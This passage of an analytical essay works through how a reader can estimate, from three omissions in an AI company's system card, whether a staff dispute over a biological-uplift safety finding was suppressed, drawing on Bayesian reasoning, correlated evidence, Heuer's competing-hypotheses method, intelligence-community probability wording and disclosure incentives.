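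Before opening the card, the reader puts the chance of such a dispute at 20 per cent. This is a guess, because leaked cases are too biased to give a base rate.

### The three omissions

Both of Quillon's earlier cards included an uplift trial of the model's help with a dangerous biological task and named an outside evaluator, but the new card has no uplift trial and names no evaluator. Quillon also changed its wording from testing "rules out" substantial help of this kind to testing "does not indicate" it.

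The reader searches the rest of the card and Quillon's other publications, finds none of the missing items, and lists competing explanations for their absence before assigning any numbers.

| Omission | Baseline | Rival causes | Probability with a dispute | Probability without one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uplift trial | In both earlier cards | Model no more capable than the last; better test planned; no time | 30% | 10% | 3 |
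| "Rules out" is now "does not indicate" | Stronger phrase in both earlier cards | Lawyers' advice; more careful drafters; no trial to rely on | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| No outside evaluator named | One named in both earlier cards | Evaluator asked for anonymity; contract ended; no time | 40% | 20% | 2 |

The ratios multiply to 12. The prior odds were 1 to 4, so the new odds are 12 to 4, and the estimate rises from 20 to 75 per cent.

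### Three clues or one

This multiplication is correct only if the omissions occur independently of one another, both in releases with a dispute and in releases without one. They probably don't, because one decision about the launch date could have caused all three. If Quillon rushed the release, it may have had no time for an uplift trial or an outside evaluator, and without a trial the drafters could not honestly write "rules out".

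*People v. Collins* (1968), a Supreme Court of California case, illustrates the danger of multiplying such clues. Witnesses to a robbery had described a blonde woman with a ponytail and a Black man with a beard and moustache in a yellow car. The prosecutor assigned a probability to each of six characteristics, multiplied the probabilities, and told the jury that the chance of a couple having all six was 1 in 12 million. The court reversed the conviction. The prosecutor had no evidence for any of the probabilities, and the characteristics overlapped, since many men with beards also have moustaches.

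The court also objected to the conclusion he drew from the result. Even if his figure was right, it implied a chance of over 40 per cent that at least one other couple fitted the description. It is easy to make the same mistake with Quillon. If the omissions were independent, a company with no dispute would produce all three only 3 times in 1,000. The probability that Quillon had no dispute was much higher, at 25 per cent, even in the calculation that treated the clues as independent.

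The reader's percentages are as poorly supported as the prosecutor's. They imply that about 14 per cent of cards drop an uplift trial (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10%), and we could use a large file of cards to check whether this is roughly right. But we could not confirm the 30 and 10 per cent guesses separately, because nobody knows which releases involved a dispute.

Overlap is easier to allow for. Suppose Quillon rushes 18 per cent of releases that involve a dispute and 6 per cent of the others, because testers who are short of time are more likely to object to the conclusion. A rushed release always has all three omissions. In other releases the omissions occur independently, just often enough to keep the totals in the reader's log the same. There are then four possible situations:

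| Situation | Before reading the card | Probability of all three omissions | After reading the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute and rush | 3.6% | 100% | 42% |
| Dispute, no rush | 16.4% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Rush, no dispute | 4.8% | 100% | 56% |
| Neither | 75.2% | 0.06% | 1% |

The estimated probability of a dispute is now 43 per cent, and the joint likelihood ratio is about 3 instead of 12. Once the reader knows the trial is missing, the weaker wording has a probability of 66 per cent if there is a dispute and 64 per cent if there is none, so the wording adds almost no evidence. The general rule is to multiply the ratio for the first omission by the ratio for each later one, calculated *given the omissions before it*.

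The joint ratio could also be lower than 3. If Quillon rushed 6 per cent of releases whether or not there was a dispute, and each omission kept its own ratio, the joint ratio would be about 1.4 and the estimate 25 per cent. In Young and colleagues' model, a source's ignorance can "explain away" its silence, and haste can likewise explain away Quillon's omissions.

People often fail to make this correction. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which many participants counted overlapping signals twice and so changed their beliefs too much.

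The result also depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior | Estimate if the omissions are independent (ratio 12) | Estimate if a rush could cause all three (ratio 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 14% |
| 10% | 57% | 25% |
| 20% | 75% | 43% |
| 30% | 84% | 56% |
| 50% | 92% | 75% |

A reader who starts at 50 per cent and handles the clues correctly reaches 75 per cent, but so does one who starts at 20 per cent and counts the rush three times. The reader should therefore publish the prior along with the result.

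### Heuer's method

Intelligence analysts have a procedure for comparing explanations without giving the favourite an advantage. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, collected articles he had written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. One chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, sets out eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
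2. List the evidence and arguments, including things that ought to be there and are not.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and judge how well each item fits each hypothesis.
4. Improve the hypotheses and remove evidence that does not help to choose between them.
5. Try to disprove each hypothesis.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and ask what would follow if they were wrong.
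7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are.
8. Name future events that would change the conclusion.

Dhami et al. (2019) describe the method as a way to avoid confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Heuer advises analysts to work along the rows before working down the columns, because an analyst who considers one hypothesis at a time will usually find plenty of evidence that fits it. He compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not with which illness. Similarly, Quillon's omissions are good evidence of a rush, but they fit a rush with a dispute exactly as well as a rush without one.

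Heuer's hypotheses compete with each other, but haste and disagreement can occur together, as they did at OpenAI before the release of GPT-4o. A table with one column for haste and another for disagreement would push the reader to choose between them. Separate columns for haste alone, disagreement alone, both, and neither avoid this.

In 1998, American intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would soon test a nuclear weapon, and India then tested one. Heuer used this example to argue that analysts can mishandle missing evidence. He said the agencies had confused an unproven hypothesis with a disproved one, since India might have been hiding its preparations. Before writing that there is no evidence of something, an analyst should ask whether any evidence would be visible if it were true.

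Quillon's new phrase raises the same question, because testing that "does not indicate" a dangerous ability may have been too weak to find it. That would matter for safety even if everyone at Quillon agreed on the wording, so the reader should report the change either way.

Heuer calls his procedure "proven", but the chapter illustrates it with invented evidence, and he admits that it cannot guarantee a correct answer. The procedure mainly helps Quillon's reader decide where to look next.

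### What would separate the explanations

If Quillon were asked whether it rushed the release, a "yes" would leave the estimate at 43 per cent, because the two most likely situations both involve a rush. A believable "no" would raise it to 67 per cent, because it would rule out the best innocent explanation. The reader needs questions whose answers would differ between the two most likely situations, and should write down beforehand what each answer would mean.

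| Test | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Quillon whether anyone who worked on the assessment objected to its conclusion | "Yes", or a refusal from a company that usually answers such questions | A specific "no" |
| Wait 60 days for a corrected card | No correction of the three omissions | A completed trial and a named evaluator |
| Compare the next card | The trial is still missing, with no explanation, after an unhurried release | The trial is back, with results for Quillon 4 as well |
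| Read an outside evaluator's report | The evaluator met staff who disputed the conclusion | The evaluator could talk freely to the staff involved and found no such dispute |
| Watch for departures | A former employee says, under her own name, that managers overruled an objection | A former employee who knew the assessment and is free to speak supports it |

The question to Quillon should be worded to cover objections to the conclusion itself, because Anthropic's answer to METR about whistleblowing covered only broken rules.

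Some of these results would be much more informative than others. Suppose Quillon would have a 50 per cent chance of restoring the missing material within 60 days if there were no dispute, but only a 10 per cent chance if there were one. A corrected card within that time would lower the estimated probability of a dispute from 43 to 13 per cent, and the lack of one would raise it to 58 per cent. An unexplained resignation would barely change the estimate, and neither would the absence of resignations.

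An outside evaluator's own objection would show that Quillon had left out a criticism, but not that Quillon's staff shared it.

### Wording the conclusion

American intelligence agencies have to follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that gives probability words fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
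| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, a suppressed dispute at Quillon is "likely" at 75 per cent and "unlikely" at 43 per cent, so treating the omissions as independent would have reversed the published conclusion. But "unlikely" also covers 21 per cent, and most people would find it an odd word for 43 per cent, which is close to even, so it is better to give the number too.

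In a CIA survey, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers broadly agreed on the meaning of "likely" and "probable", but not on the meaning of the vaguer terms "possible", "might" and "we believe". The policy officers also consistently gave lower probabilities than the analysts, so a writer cannot assume that readers will take a phrase as it was meant.

ODNI also distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. Analysts may not state both in the same sentence, because readers confuse them, and they must explain the basis for their uncertainty. According to the US National Intelligence University (NIU), the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons was among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it.

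The directive also requires analysts to separate information from judgment, consider other explanations and, where appropriate, name what would change their minds. A finding about Quillon could read:

Quillon's card for Quillon 4 includes no uplift trial and names no outside evaluator, although the company's two previous cards had both. Quillon also now writes that testing "does not indicate" substantial help with biological tasks, where it previously wrote "rules out". It is unlikely (about 40 per cent) that managers suppressed a serious staff dispute over this conclusion. A rushed release could explain all three changes. Confidence in this estimate is low because it rests on guesses about how often such changes occur. A corrected card that included the missing trial would lower it below 15 per cent.

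The first two sentences are facts that anyone with the three cards can check, and they would still be true if the explanation were wrong. The finding does not claim that a dispute caused the omissions, because the rush probably caused them even if there was a dispute.

The finding about Quillon names no dissenter. Suppose 12 people worked on the assessment and, if there was a dispute, one of them started it. If nothing distinguishes them, the chance that any particular person did so is 43 per cent divided by 12, or less than 4 per cent. People often stop posting online or go unnamed in acknowledgements for other reasons, so neither singles out a dissenter. Naming someone could attribute to her an opinion she doesn't hold or, if the guess is right, lose her the job she was protecting by staying quiet. ODNI lets analysts include personal information only where a specific analytic purpose requires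 it, and a name would not make this finding more useful.

### When scrutiny rewards silence

If readers criticise Quillon for every visible gap, it may publish a shorter card next time. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models this problem for environmental reports by a company with two activities, each of which turns out well or badly. The manager may not know both results when he reports, and outsiders can't tell what he knows. An activist may audit the company and penalise it for reporting good news while hiding bad news.

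The penalty matters when the manager knows of one good result and one bad one. With no penalty, he reports only the good one. If the expected penalty is greater than the most he could gain by hiding the bad result, he reports either both or neither. His choice depends on the probability *r* that an activity turns out well and the probability *θ* that he knows how it turned out. He reports both if *r* is below 1/(2 − *θ*) and neither if it is above.

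Suppose *r* is 0.8. If the manager knows each result half the time, the threshold is 0.67, and he reports nothing. If he knows it 90 per cent of the time, the threshold is 0.91, and he reports both. A company with a good reputation gains little by announcing a success that everyone expected and loses a lot by admitting a failure. If outsiders also know that its managers are often badly informed, they are less likely to take its silence as a sign that it is hiding a failure.

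Lyon and Maxwell think their analysis applies wherever an incomplete statement may look hypocritical, which would include system cards. If so, the companies most likely to go quiet under pressure are those with good reputations and little testing, and requiring them to test more would make outside scrutiny work better.

Pressure can also increase disclosure. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study which found that major oil companies, on average, doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill. LSE (2016) describes a study of thousands of companies in 46 countries, which found that outside scrutiny and global norms of transparency were key influences on how selectively companies disclosed. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, senders withheld information according to how they expected receivers to react, so ignoring gaps may encourage more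 withholding.

To judge how open each company is, readers should compare its card with a list of what a good card should contain, rather than with its own earlier cards. Suppose the list has 20 items. Quillon used to publish all 20 and now publishes 17, while a rival has always published 4. Quillon has three omissions by either comparison. The rival has 16 omissions from the list but none compared with its earlier cards. Anyone who asks Quillon about its missing trial should also ask the rival whether it has ever run one.

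It also helps to treat explained gaps more leniently than unexplained ones. If Quillon had written that it ran out of time for the uplift trial, readers could fairly have criticised the schedule, but they should have credited the company for admitting it. If readers are equally harsh whether or not Quillon explains a gap, it has little reason to explain the next one.
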